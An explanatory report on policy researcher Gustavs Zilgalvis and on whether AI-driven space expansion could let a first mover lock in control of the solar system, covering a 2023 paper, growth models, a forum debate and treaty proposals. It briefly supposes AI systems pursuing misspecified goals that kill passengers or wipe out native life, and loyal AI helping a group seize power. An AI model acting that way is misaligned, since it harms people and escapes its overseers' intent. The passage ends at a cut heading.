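# Gustavs Zilgalvis on transformative AI, rapid space expansion and the concentration of power

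## Who is Gustavs Zilgalvis, and what has he said about AI and space?

Gustavs Zilgalvis is a policy researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and outer space. In 2022 he and Bartu Kaleagasi launched the Center for Space Governance, a non-profit research organization. His two subjects together raise a question about power, because if AI made expansion into space very fast, whoever expanded first might take and keep a large share of the energy and materials there.

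Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effects, and means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Space governance is the set of treaties, laws, norms and institutions that regulate what people do beyond Earth. Its legal basis is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars states from claiming territory in space. Space resources are energy, materials and locations beyond Earth, including lunar ice, sunlight and other star systems.

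Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as one group's control of resources, becomes very hard to reverse. Jonas Vollmer of Polaris Ventures applied the idea to space in a 2024 talk. According to Miller's summary in *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024* (2024), Vollmer argued that early settlements will be hard to change once they exist, so the first decisions about governing them matter most. Lock-in can happen without force or bad intent, since a settlement's founding rules might outlast everyone who was in a position to change them.

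### From physics to AI policy

Zilgalvis trained as a physicist. His student profile at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Gustavs Zilgalvis*, lists a first-class degree in theoretical physics from University College London and research in computational high-energy physics published in SciPost Physics and SciPost Physics Core. He moved into policy through a summer research fellowship in AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center that studied long-run risks to humanity. The profile gives no year for the degree or the fellowship. At Stanford, he was in the class of 2025 of the master's program in international policy and specialized in cyber policy and security.

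While a student at Stanford, he was a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, the American policy research organization, according to podcast notes from Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology. He studied the geopolitics and economics of AI development. RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which hosted him, advises decision-makers on "consequential challenges to civilization and global security" and lists AI first among them. Foresight Institute's biography for his 2025 fellowship, *Gustavs Zilgalvis*, also lists a scholarship at Stanford's Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation, a post as associate at the investment firm Lux Capital, and earlier consulting on policy development and strategy for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

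His current work is less certain. The Org's *Gustavs Zilgalvis*, an entry in a directory of company staff, lists him as a fellow at Fifty Years, a San Francisco venture capital firm, and as a consultant at Google DeepMind. It also lists his time at Stanford as finished, which makes it the latest account of his career, but the entry is undated and comes from a third party. It says he was director of the Center for Space Governance from 2022 to 2024. Foresight's 2025 biography still calls him "a founding Director", a title that may describe the Center's history more than his current duties.

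### The Center for Space Governance

On July 10 the Center for Space Governance (2022) announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about using evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Kaleagasi and Zilgalvis signed the post. They wanted to "define and map the field of space governance", and planned to spend the following months on a research agenda about its long-term implications. They were also looking for research fellows and affiliates to join from August to October. A reply to a reader's question said the core team was the two founders, who were then taking on their first members.

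The post is short and does not mention AI. Its stated starting point was *Space governance*, a recent guide to the field by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact. 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 to 500 people worked directly on space governance, but that fewer than five researched it from a longtermist perspective, which gives great moral weight to effects on the far future. Those few did perhaps one full-time job's worth of work between them, so two founders and a few summer fellows were a sizeable addition. 80,000 Hours thought progress was feasible on topics such as arms control and space debris, but warned that other parts of the field could be unusually speculative. The question of who would control other star systems after an AI-driven expansion is surely one of those parts.

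*Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, published by Richards, Cernev and colleagues in June 2023, is the Center's best-documented research. It surveys the uses of AI in space and their risks. Zilgalvis is the fourth of the five authors and Kaleagasi the fifth, and both listed the Center as an affiliation. The lead author, Catherine Richards, worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

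In September 2024 both founders spoke at the California workshop that Miller wrote up. Kaleagasi discussed a near-term issue, how NASA might move from government space stations to commercial ones and what funding and regulation that would take. The Space Generation Advisory Council's *Future Space Generations* nonetheless names the Center, along with the Space Futures Initiative, as an organization set up specifically to address long-term risks in space.

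### What he has published on space

Four items make up Zilgalvis's known public work on space.

| Date | Work | His part | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2022 | Launch post of the Center for Space Governance | Signed with Kaleagasi | Full text |
| June 15, 2023 | *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* | Fourth of five authors | Full text |
| 2024 | "The Path to Mars Governance", a talk at Foresight's Vision Weekend Europe | Sole speaker | Recording |
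| September 2024 | "Space Governance on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence", a workshop talk | Sole speaker | Title only |

Zilgalvis has no known article, report or essay under his sole name on AI and space, and he has set out no written view on whether rapid space expansion would concentrate power. His only publicly available solo statement is *The Path to Mars Governance @ Vision Weekend Europe 2024*, a recorded talk on governing Mars that Foresight posted without a transcript.

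The title of Zilgalvis's September 2024 talk directly connects AI and space, but Miller notes that he did not permit publication of his remarks. One other speaker at the workshop made the same choice, so the refusal may not mean much. The title shows that by then Zilgalvis was thinking about space governance as something to work out before or during the arrival of AGI. It does not show how soon he expected AGI, how much he thought it would speed up expansion, or who he thought would benefit. Vollmer's talk at the same event, "Post-AGI Space Governance", covered related ground and has a public summary, but it isn't evidence of what Zilgalvis said.

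### The 2023 paper: what AI does in space

The 2023 paper is therefore the only full text on AI and space that carries his name. It appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Space Technologies* as a Perspective, a reasoned overview. Its five authors argue from other people's results and report no experiment or model of their own. All five state that they made a substantial intellectual contribution, so outsiders can't tell which passages are Zilgalvis's.

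Richards and colleagues sort space activity into three "economies", according to where the equipment is and whom it serves. The Earth-for-space economy consists of ground infrastructure for observing or reaching space, such as telescopes and launch pads. The space-for-Earth economy uses equipment in space to improve life on Earth, and telecommunications satellites are the standard example. The space-for-space economy covers whatever helps people sustain themselves in orbit and beyond, such as space stations.

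Astronomy provides the firmest examples of AI in the Earth-for-space economy. New observatories produce more data than people could analyze, so astronomers hand much of it to machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples. The paper cites models that outperform humans at finding planets. Astronomers trained them on large libraries of light curves, which record a star's brightness over time and show a slight dip when a planet crosses in front. Other models classify stars, galaxies and quasars, or detect rare events such as supernovae and merging black holes. Engineers can also train software on data from past missions to improve rocket engines, save propellant and plan landings. The paper cites SpaceX's reusable Falcon 9 rocket as a case where automated responses are already useful. Researchers can also try out food production for future settlements, such as vertical farms and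 tanks of microalgae, in a "digital twin", a computer simulation that mirrors a real system closely enough to test changes on it.

Many space-for-Earth uses were also running or in development by 2023. Machine learning helps satellite networks resist jamming and manage their energy, and one method for estimating wind speed from satellite data reached 85% accuracy. The European Space Agency was building a digital twin of the whole Earth to predict natural and human events. The paper counts about 36,500 pieces of orbital debris larger than 10 centimeters and describes algorithms that steer satellites clear of collisions, with "intelligent garbage trucks" as a later possibility. It also lists two tools for asteroid defense, a neural network that spots objects on course for Earth and a program called the Deflector Selector that works out which technology could deflect one. NASA's DART mission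 had just tested deflection with a spacecraft that used autonomous navigation to find an asteroid, then hit it and changed its orbit.

The paper offers less evidence about the space-for-space economy and describes the AI involved as "mostly speculative", though some of it already existed. The Curiosity rover on Mars picks its own rock targets for analysis, and the Parker Solar Probe adjusts its heat shield as it flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Software from the European Space Agency could let a spacecraft replan its tasks when it finds something unexpected in its data. Virtual assistants might repair air and water systems, monitor a crew's moods, or track the vital signs of astronauts in cryogenic sleep.

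The paper then discusses "artificial astronauts", which are either humanoid robots or cybernetically enhanced humans. The authors think these are more likely than ordinary people to staff a full space-for-space economy, because conditions are harsh and journeys are long. They picture self-maintaining workforces on asteroids, moons and planets that find, mine and process materials there, supply industry in space, and perhaps make whole planets habitable for life from Earth. They give no dates or probabilities for these developments.

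### The 2023 paper: what could go wrong

The first group of risks consists of technical faults that grow into disasters. One is misaligned goals, where a system pursues what its designers specified at the expense of what they wanted. In one hypothetical example, a space tourism company sets its maintenance software to cut costs and maximize launches. The software ignores wear on the equipment and passengers die, much as faulty O-ring seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In another, artificial astronauts preparing a planet for humans wipe out the life already there. Bad data and failed connections could do as much harm. If a radiation monitor stops communicating with the system that positions a station's shields, everyone aboard could suffer. An untested asteroid defense that misjudges its target could cause the impact it was meant to prevent.

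These cases are hypothetical. The paper's argument for taking them seriously is that engineers have few chances to test space systems under real conditions and lack the rich data that makers of self-driving cars, for example, can collect on Earth. Both points are sound for missions to new places, but they are weaker for Earth orbit, where operators have decades of experience.

The second group of risks, those that come from weak governance, includes arms races, which the authors define as nations accelerating their competitive moves in pursuit of military technological superiority. They think rivalry between great powers, combined with commercial incentives, may well produce an "AI-space race" that develops faster than the law. Their most worrying example concerns nuclear weapons. Much of the network that commanders use to detect attacks and pass on orders runs through space, and newer weapons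 leave them less time to decide. States therefore have a reason to let software make more of the decisions, which could allow a misreading or accident to escalate into a war nobody intended. This incentive is plausible, but the authors do not estimate how large the danger is.

The authors also worry about attacks. Their only example of a hostile act in space that has already happened is satellite jamming in the war between Russia and Ukraine. They foresee cyberattacks on satellites and, later, autonomous weapons in orbit that hostile groups could use against people on Earth or in space settlements. Solar storms and debris could also knock out satellites that people have come to rely on too heavily, disrupting transport and the internet and perhaps causing social unrest.

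The last group of concerns is moral. AI might displace human astronauts, and sentient machines, if anyone builds them, might have a claim to protection from harsh conditions and from being switched off. The authors also worry that people will carry harmful biases into space through AI that lays the foundations of settlements. This concern is the closest they come to the idea of lock-in, but they treat it as a matter of fairness and don't ask whether later generations could undo the result. Their main remedy is an international standard that extends NASA's existing framework for ethical AI to military uses.

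The paper is not about transformative AI, in the sense of AI that brings change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It mentions AGI once, in passing, as one of the broader philosophical questions it leaves aside. Most of its examples are narrow systems that each do one job, and the AI used in orbit so far has been closer to these than to the artificial astronauts. According to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space*, Stanford researchers first brought machine learning to robots aboard the International Space Station only in 2025, and it helped the robots plan movements 50% to 60% faster.

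Among the paper's examples, only the self-maintaining workforce bears on rapid expansion into space, which would require machines that mine, manufacture and keep themselves running with little human help. The paper presents these machines as a way to cope with distance and radiation. It does not discuss how fast such a workforce could multiply, or whether the first state or company to own one could shut out the rest.

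## Could AI make expansion into space fast, and could the first to expand keep control?

Zilgalvis has not argued either point in print. He comes closest in a remark in the 2023 paper, where Richards and colleagues expect the pace and extent of space settlement to depend closely on advances in AI. Others have made the argument in much more detail.

### From automated research to automated industry

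The obvious obstacle to fast expansion is cost. Richards and colleagues put the price of launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit at about $1,500, and Miller reports a 2024 estimate of about $1.2 million per kilogram landed on the Moon. Nobody will ship an industrial economy off Earth at those prices, so machines would have to build more machines in space. The case for expecting that soon begins with research.

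*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) begins by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work, was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025, because each year models became about ten times cheaper to run and developers had about 2.5 times as much hardware to run them on. As long as AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once it does as much as humans, the total starts to grow at nearly AI's pace. The authors think AI will probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it well within one.

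In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, so AI abilities grow faster and faster. The authors give roughly even odds that software improvements alone could sustain one. Their conservative projection assumes no such explosion, but still has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

Progress doesn't rise in proportion to research effort, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working in parallel get in each other's way. The authors model both effects and estimate that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold rise in total research effort. Their allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment raises the requirement to about 10,000-fold. The conservative projection is still a thousand times greater than this requirement.

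That allowance is a guess, and it matters more for space than for most fields. The authors point out that average progress across fields could reach a century's worth in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. The average could therefore be high while the hardware needed for space advanced slowly. For example, a mining robot can't be tested on an asteroid until it gets there, however many AI systems work on its design.

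The next step is automating factories, where extra machines now eventually stand idle for lack of people to run them. If AI can direct the work and robots can do it, that limit mostly disappears, and robots can mine materials, assemble more robots and build the next factory. This would cause an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production with little human labour. The authors think output could double every few years, or even every few months, at current manufacturing rates. Judging by how fast living things reproduce, doubling in days or weeks seems physically possible. Growth would be slower at first because people would have to help build the first capable robots. In 2025, the authors compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person".

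An economy growing like this would have plenty of energy on Earth before it needed to leave. Humans produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The authors calculate that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times as much energy as humans produce now. Solar farms in space could capture over a billion times more than that.

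The billion comes from geometry. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 149.6 million kilometers. Earth intercepts only a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometers. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives

πr² / 4πd² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The Sun's whole output is therefore about 2.2 billion times what reaches Earth.

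Energy use would have to double about 13 times to grow from its present level to all the sunlight that hits Earth, and another 31 times to reach the Sun's whole output. That would take 44 years at one doubling a year, or less than four years at one a month. These figures show how much depends on the doubling time, but they are no use as a forecast because they leave out travel times, waste heat and shortages of particular materials.

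*The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that if AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, anyone who thought space development plausible this century should now think it plausible within two decades. That assumes space technology would speed up as much as technology overall, which is doubtful. In the 2024 talk that Miller summarized, Vollmer suggested that AGI by 2028 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030 could bring large-scale space exploration within decades rather than centuries. According to *How to make the future better*, the people who would have to write the rules don't seriously discuss limits on expansion, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely.

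"Decades rather than centuries" seems reasonable to me if self-expanding industry arrives, but I wouldn't put much weight on any particular year.

### How a lead on Earth could grow

A lead in space would have to start from a lead on Earth. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the country that leads in AI could reach a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the whole world, through economic growth alone and without attacking anyone. The essay was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson calls it speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

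Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that both grow at 3% a year keep the same ratio of sizes. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the rest of this argument fails.

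The essay represents accelerating growth with a simple formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and everyone else together has 40, k is 0.001, and the two sides neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

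| Time | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Most of the divergence comes late. The formula gives the leader infinite output just before time 17, so it can only describe growth up to the point where some physical or technical limit takes over.

No country is close to the starting position in this example. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country produces more than a quarter of world output. This is a serious problem for a would-be leader because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. If the United States cut itself off with 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it.

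Davidson replies that the leader needs more than half of world output, and that AI might help it get there. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold because it is already a quarter. One historical case is weak evidence that AI would have this effect. A bloc is an easier route to a majority, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

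Breaking off trade would reduce output, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a split that cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could use the threat of a split to negotiate better terms or could withdraw gradually. An economy that doubled every year would make up a threefold loss in about 19 months. The argument is weakest in assuming that everyone loses the same share of output. A leader that relied on foreign factories more than foreigners relied on its AI could fall below half and lose the race.

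### Copying, and the effort to prevent it

Davidson finds it more convincing to object that others could copy the leader's technology. Those behind can imitate what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for long periods. AI itself is easy to imitate. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing how performance improved with more computing at the time of use, made similar systems easier to build. Foreign developers can also train their models on the outputs of any AI they can pay to use, and foreign buyers can take robots apart to copy them.

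Commerce would push in the same direction. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so an American AI company would earn a lot by telling, say, German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made Americans richer, against the wishes of competing companies and to the detriment of other democracies.

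Davidson replies that some leaders might make the effort anyway. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI could block any trade it wanted to. Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Davidson is unsure how fast technology would spread after AGI or how hard it would be to stop. The argument depends on this, because the figures in the table assume that no technology spreads.

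A successful bloc might also worry that some of its members would later use the same strategy against the rest. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Companies coordinate better than countries, so they might guard their technology better. Davidson supposes that one company monopolizes the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and has nine months before rivals catch up. If that stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson originally thought such fast doubling was unlikely soon after AGI, but later added a note calling it more plausible if a software intelligence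 explosion came first. He considers this outcome plausible but unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to step in.

### What the Sun's energy adds to a lead

Davidson's Grabbing New Resources Argument is that a country could use a temporary lead to seize resources that nobody owns, above all the solar energy that misses Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar move, in which an early leader builds huge solar farms on the high seas or in space. Others would find this physical presence hard to challenge, even where the leader's legal right to be there is unclear.

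Whether this would make the leader dominant depends on how much it could take. If a country with 60% of world output takes 60% of the solar system's resources, its share stays the same, though it has far more energy in absolute terms. If it takes more than 90%, it becomes dominant. Davidson gives a reason to expect a proportional split, which is that other countries would see what was coming and resist. But the leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, or gain advantages from moving first that its size alone wouldn't give it. The essay doesn't settle which outcome is more likely.

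Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. In the worked example, the smaller economy follows the same curve as the larger one, with a delay of 8.3 units of time. At time 16 it is far behind, but if the leader then reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the follower catches up after that delay. Davidson argues that the leader can use this time to claim resources in space. A country that takes 90% of the solar system while it has 90% of world output keeps that share after everyone else has learned to build the same machines.

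This also weakens the objection that rivals could copy the technology. Copying a robot's design would not give a rival the resources of an asteroid that someone else has already mined. Copying early would still help, because several countries would then reach space at about the same time and none would have much of a head start.

### Does moving first win the solar system?

Users of an online forum debated whether moving first would be enough to keep control. They were discussing three stages of competition for the long-term future, for control of Earth, then of the Sun's energy, then of the galaxy. The writer who proposed the stages is most worried about a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids to build collectors, which would power more mining. In the writer's model, a first mover's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four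 years, so a rival that started four years after a $500 million project would need to invest $40 billion to catch up.

The writer estimated that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build, but conceded when a reader asked why that the range was a subjective opinion. It was based partly on a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg about dismantling Mercury for material, and partly on an unpublished model. In the same model, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years, or 83% of their combined total. That is a large lead but still short of Davidson's 90%. The writer also argued that the leader could use its energy to destroy the rival's collectors, but this is a claim about war and needs its own evidence.

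Another participant doubted that a long head start would ever happen, because anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, where every capable power would already be racing to grow and none would choose to pause for a year. The writer answered that a weaker country might put all its effort into space while stronger ones were busy on Earth, perhaps disguising its swarm as an asteroid mine, but was only about 20% sure that anyone could hide a swarm. A third participant thought secrecy would be difficult because going from today's small space-mining companies to self-copying factories would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo program.

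Sunlight is also difficult to keep. Collectors closer to the Sun shade those farther out, so a latecomer could build inside the first mover's swarm and take its light. The writer expected competitors to build closer and closer to the Sun until their equipment could not withstand the heat, with the best design winning. That may still leave a single winner, but not necessarily the one who started first.

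Davidson asked whether anything about the solar system favored the first mover, or whether the argument was just about accelerating growth in a new place. Davidson guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space. The worked example supports this, since the leader's share rises from 60% to 93% while its output grows 25-fold, and sunlight on a small part of the oceans or deserts could support a hundredfold increase in energy use. The writer agreed that the two arguments were similar but thought a leader might be able to shut others out of space. The writer put the chance that events on Earth would settle the long-term future at about 70%, and gave nearly all the remaining probability to the contest for the Sun.

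In a separate exchange, a defender of the lock-in idea argued that some early advantages would survive the arrival of AGI, including physical access to asteroids and the lunar poles, the institutions that existed at the time, and the first military systems in orbit. A critic replied that, by the same reasoning, AGI would lock in everything else, from dictatorships and class differences to the market position of every large company. If AGI did that, the critic said, the sensible response would be to worry about AGI, because nobody could repair all the world's inequalities in the decade or so before it arrived.

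The critic has a point about the cause, because the means of lock-in that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists, such as always-loyal automated armies and AI systems that preserve a regime's values, would work as well on Earth as in orbit. But almost nobody owns anything in space yet, so governments could agree on how to share it without first taking it from someone. That is much easier than redistributing land or wealth.

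The critic also found it puzzling that people could build an AI with superhuman ability in science but not in law, diplomacy or government. An AI able to open up the solar system might also be able to work out how to share it. The defender replied that leaders might not listen to the AI, and that a government already on course to own most of the Sun's energy would have an obvious reason to ignore it.

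## What rules could be set before or during an AI transition?

The Outer Space Treaty already bars countries from taking territory in space. Under Article II, space and everything in it are not subject to "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or ...". Article I gives all states the freedom to explore and use space, with free access to every area of celestial bodies. A country may therefore land machines on an asteroid and work there, but it may not claim the asteroid or shut others out.

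The Outer Space Treaty does not settle who owns material mined in space. On one reading, mining is like fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. On a stricter reading, a country that uses up a whole asteroid has appropriated it "by means of use". The difference hardly matters while missions bring home small samples, but it would become very important if self-copying machines could take asteroids apart.

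Sunlight is a harder case. Miller reports that Chris Johnson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organization, asked at the 2024 workshop whether the "Lotus principle" applies in space. That principle allows states to do anything that international law does not expressly prohibit. If it applies, a country could perhaps surround the Sun with solar collectors without breaking Article II, because the country would claim no territory. Johnson also warned that enforcement methods developed on Earth may not work in space.

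### How governments read the treaty

Since 2015, the U.S. Code's *Asteroid resource and space resource rights* has allowed U.S. citizens who recover a space resource commercially to own, transport, use and sell it. The text was still in force, unchanged, in March 2026. It grants these rights only in accordance with the "international obligations of the United States", so it gives no right to anything the treaty forbids taking and can't settle the dispute over Article II.

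The law is also vague about what a citizen can own. Congress defined a space resource as any "abiotic resource in situ in outer space", according to an analysis in The Space Review, an online magazine on space policy. Land isn't alive, so the definition seems to cover land as well as water and minerals. Private ownership of land on the Moon, backed by American courts, would be hard to reconcile with the ban on national appropriation.

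The United States and seven partners were the first to sign the Artemis Accords, in 2020. These non-binding principles follow the American position on mining, affirming that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Signatories also accept "safety zones", areas around a site where other operators should coordinate with whoever is working there. The first operator to reach a good site is also the first to announce a safety zone there, although the zone does not make the site its property.

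More than 40 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, according to 80,000 Hours, while China and Russia are planning a lunar base with a rival framework. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own laws on owning space resources. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have set stricter international rules, but the biggest space powers did not join. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space now has a working group on the law of space resources, according to The Space Review's *The legal aspects of outer space settlers and settlements*, but 80,000 Hours calls it slow moving.

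New rules have support among experts. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* cites debris, geopolitical competition and the growing number of satellites as reasons for new technology and new international arrangements. But Giovanni Tricco, who studies the governance of AI in space, sees little political will to negotiate another treaty.

For now, enforcement is therefore mainly up to national governments. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and supervise them. The conference paper *Are space settlements destined to become the Falklands of space?* (2026) presents Articles II and VI as an obstacle to independent settlements, because settlers can't claim territory and a state on Earth remains responsible for them even if they no longer feel any tie to it. Under Article VI, the main check on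 a company with a large lead in AI and space would be its own government, which might prefer to share in the lead.

### What Zilgalvis and his co-authors proposed

The space treaties predate modern AI. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the technology, found that regulatory standards for AI in space were largely missing, including rules for autonomous satellites that are about to collide. In 2023, Richards and colleagues, including Zilgalvis, proposed a long list of technical, governance and moral measures.

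On the technical side, engineers would follow design standards that experts regularly review, and AI would undergo separate quality checks. Neutral third parties would look for errors and bias in the data, including data from simulated missions, and specialists would examine the algorithms for runaway behavior. Teams combining data from Earth and space would have to make sure their clocks and coordinates matched. Operators would keep logs of each system's data and decisions so investigators could learn from near misses, such as a failure in a station's water recycling.

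The authors say most about human oversight. They distinguish four levels of it, from a human in command to no human intervention. Operators would supervise a new system closely, relax their control as it proved reliable, and tighten it again when the system faced unfamiliar options or had to weigh a mission against human safety. Where mistakes could kill, as in life support or military systems, people would always keep a medium to high level of control. The authors want to add this limit to NASA's ethical framework, drawing on the US Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons. They concede that oversight is no "silver bullet", because people may be unable to intervene adequately as systems grow more complex. This problem would be much worse with transformative AI than with a Mars rover.

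Under the governance measures, each government would first regulate its own industry, then make treaties with allies, and eventually coordinate with rivals through bodies such as the United Nations or the World Trade Organization. To guard against attack, operators would hire friendly hackers to look for weaknesses, and governments would include AI in their space war games. Systems would have kill switches, early warnings and ways to isolate a breach. They would also have fail-safes, so that a satellite positioning system disrupted by a solar flare, for example, would fall back on cautious fixed rules or request human guidance.

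Other measures deal with accountability. Regulators would approve new kinds of AI before their first use, and practitioners would assess the risks during design and operation. A "living registry" would list adequate AI capabilities, subject to independent audits. The UN space committee would consult an expert board on AI or merge with it. Governments would write rules on liability for damage and, in the longer term, decide what legal identity AI should have. They would also define corporate, national and global ownership of AI systems in space.

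Under the moral measures, funders would favor projects that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals or reduce global catastrophic risks, and would put a self-sufficient space economy ahead of artificial astronauts. Regulators would consider whether their rules held back innovation. Developers would train AI on data that represents humanity's diversity, and crews would have a rulebook for handing tasks between people and machines. Displaced workers would get fair access to retraining. Another proposal is for governments to support the Artemis Accords, industry bodies and informal norms alongside UN law, because these can draw on national and commercial interests.

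Most of these measures address safety. The war games, limits on military AI and cooperation between rivals address conflict, and the protections against hacking address both. Only the line on ownership directly concerns concentrated power. The authors don't say which kind of owner they would prefer, and owning a mining robot is different from owning what it mines. A registry might help other countries notice someone building a self-maintaining workforce, but the authors propose it to find safety problems and keep requirements up to date.

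### Rules that would limit a first mover

In *How to make the future better*, the philosopher William MacAskill looks for ways to stop a country or company from using a temporary lead in technology to take resources that it could then keep. He lists ideas to investigate, and expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful.

The simplest idea is for countries to agree to delay large-scale extraction and settlement in space. A leader would then be unable to claim most of the solar system before others had learned to build the same machines. It could still grow on Earth, but its growth would stop at a far lower level because it could not use the sunlight that misses the planet.

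Rivals would have to enforce a delay on each other. MacAskill hopes they could, because factories and power stations are visible and take time to build. He compares such agreements to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. One country could limit its construction for a year, and the other could respond in kind. That works as long as the victim of cheating can still retaliate. If the leader's industry doubled every month, cheating once might put it too far ahead for its rival to do so.

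Bans could be narrower than a general delay and cover only certain types or quantities of resources. A quantity limit would cap what the leader could take, and the governments that license launches could enforce it on their own companies. A requirement for multilateral approval would let other countries refuse a claim before work began, but it would need an international body with real authority over the leading space powers, and none exists. MacAskill describes the current American stance as very permissive towards private extraction, so either rule would require the United States to change that stance. 80,000 Hours also warns that companies forced to share everything would have little reason to go to space, so a rule that was too strict could defeat its purpose.

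Leaders may find it easier to accept limits that don't bind them yet. MacAskill suggests "if… then" agreements that would take effect once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Someone would have to certify that the condition had been met, and a leader would have a strong reason to dispute it. An intelligence explosion might begin inside one company's data centers, where outsiders couldn't see it.

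The 1% trigger looks easier to check but depends on the definition. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion. Together that is already around a third of 1% of world output, and much of it comes from satellite services for customers on Earth. A useful trigger would have to count only what machines produce in space for use there. If that economy then kept doubling while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% of Earth's to equal size in

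log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings.

Governments would have more than six years to act at one doubling a year, but less than seven months at one doubling a month. In the faster case, they would need to settle the details beforehand.

MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless governments renew them. He cites Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

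A 20-year law could still last too long. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, the law would have to cope with two centuries of change. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after computers had done a set amount of computation. Expiry would most clearly limit a first mover if it covered rights, such as a mining license, because the first mover would have to ask for them again. An expiring ban could help the first mover, who would only need to block its renewal. Courts and legislatures would have to be strong enough to enforce the expiry and take back a license from its holder.

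The last proposal is a clause for new laws and treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. An alternative would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. Either version would stop a leader from claiming other star systems before anyone else could reach them. MacAskill thinks an advocate might get the clause adopted without much resistance. 80,000 Hours reasons that countries care little about gains so far in the future and can use such votes to show goodwill, though it isn't sure they behave this way. Inspectors would have to check each probe before launch, because it would be hard to catch afterward. 80,000 Hours also suggests requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to later messages from Earth.

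These rules mostly postpone deciding who should get what. Vollmer offered an illustrative answer at the 2024 workshop. According to Miller, he would reserve the solar system for people alive now and dedicate most of the rest of accessible space to "reflection procedures" that can adapt as human values change. He also wanted basic rights for humans and sentient AIs. A division like this would limit a first mover's share even after expansion began, but it would still need a rule for dividing the solar system among the people alive now.

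### Would early rules last?

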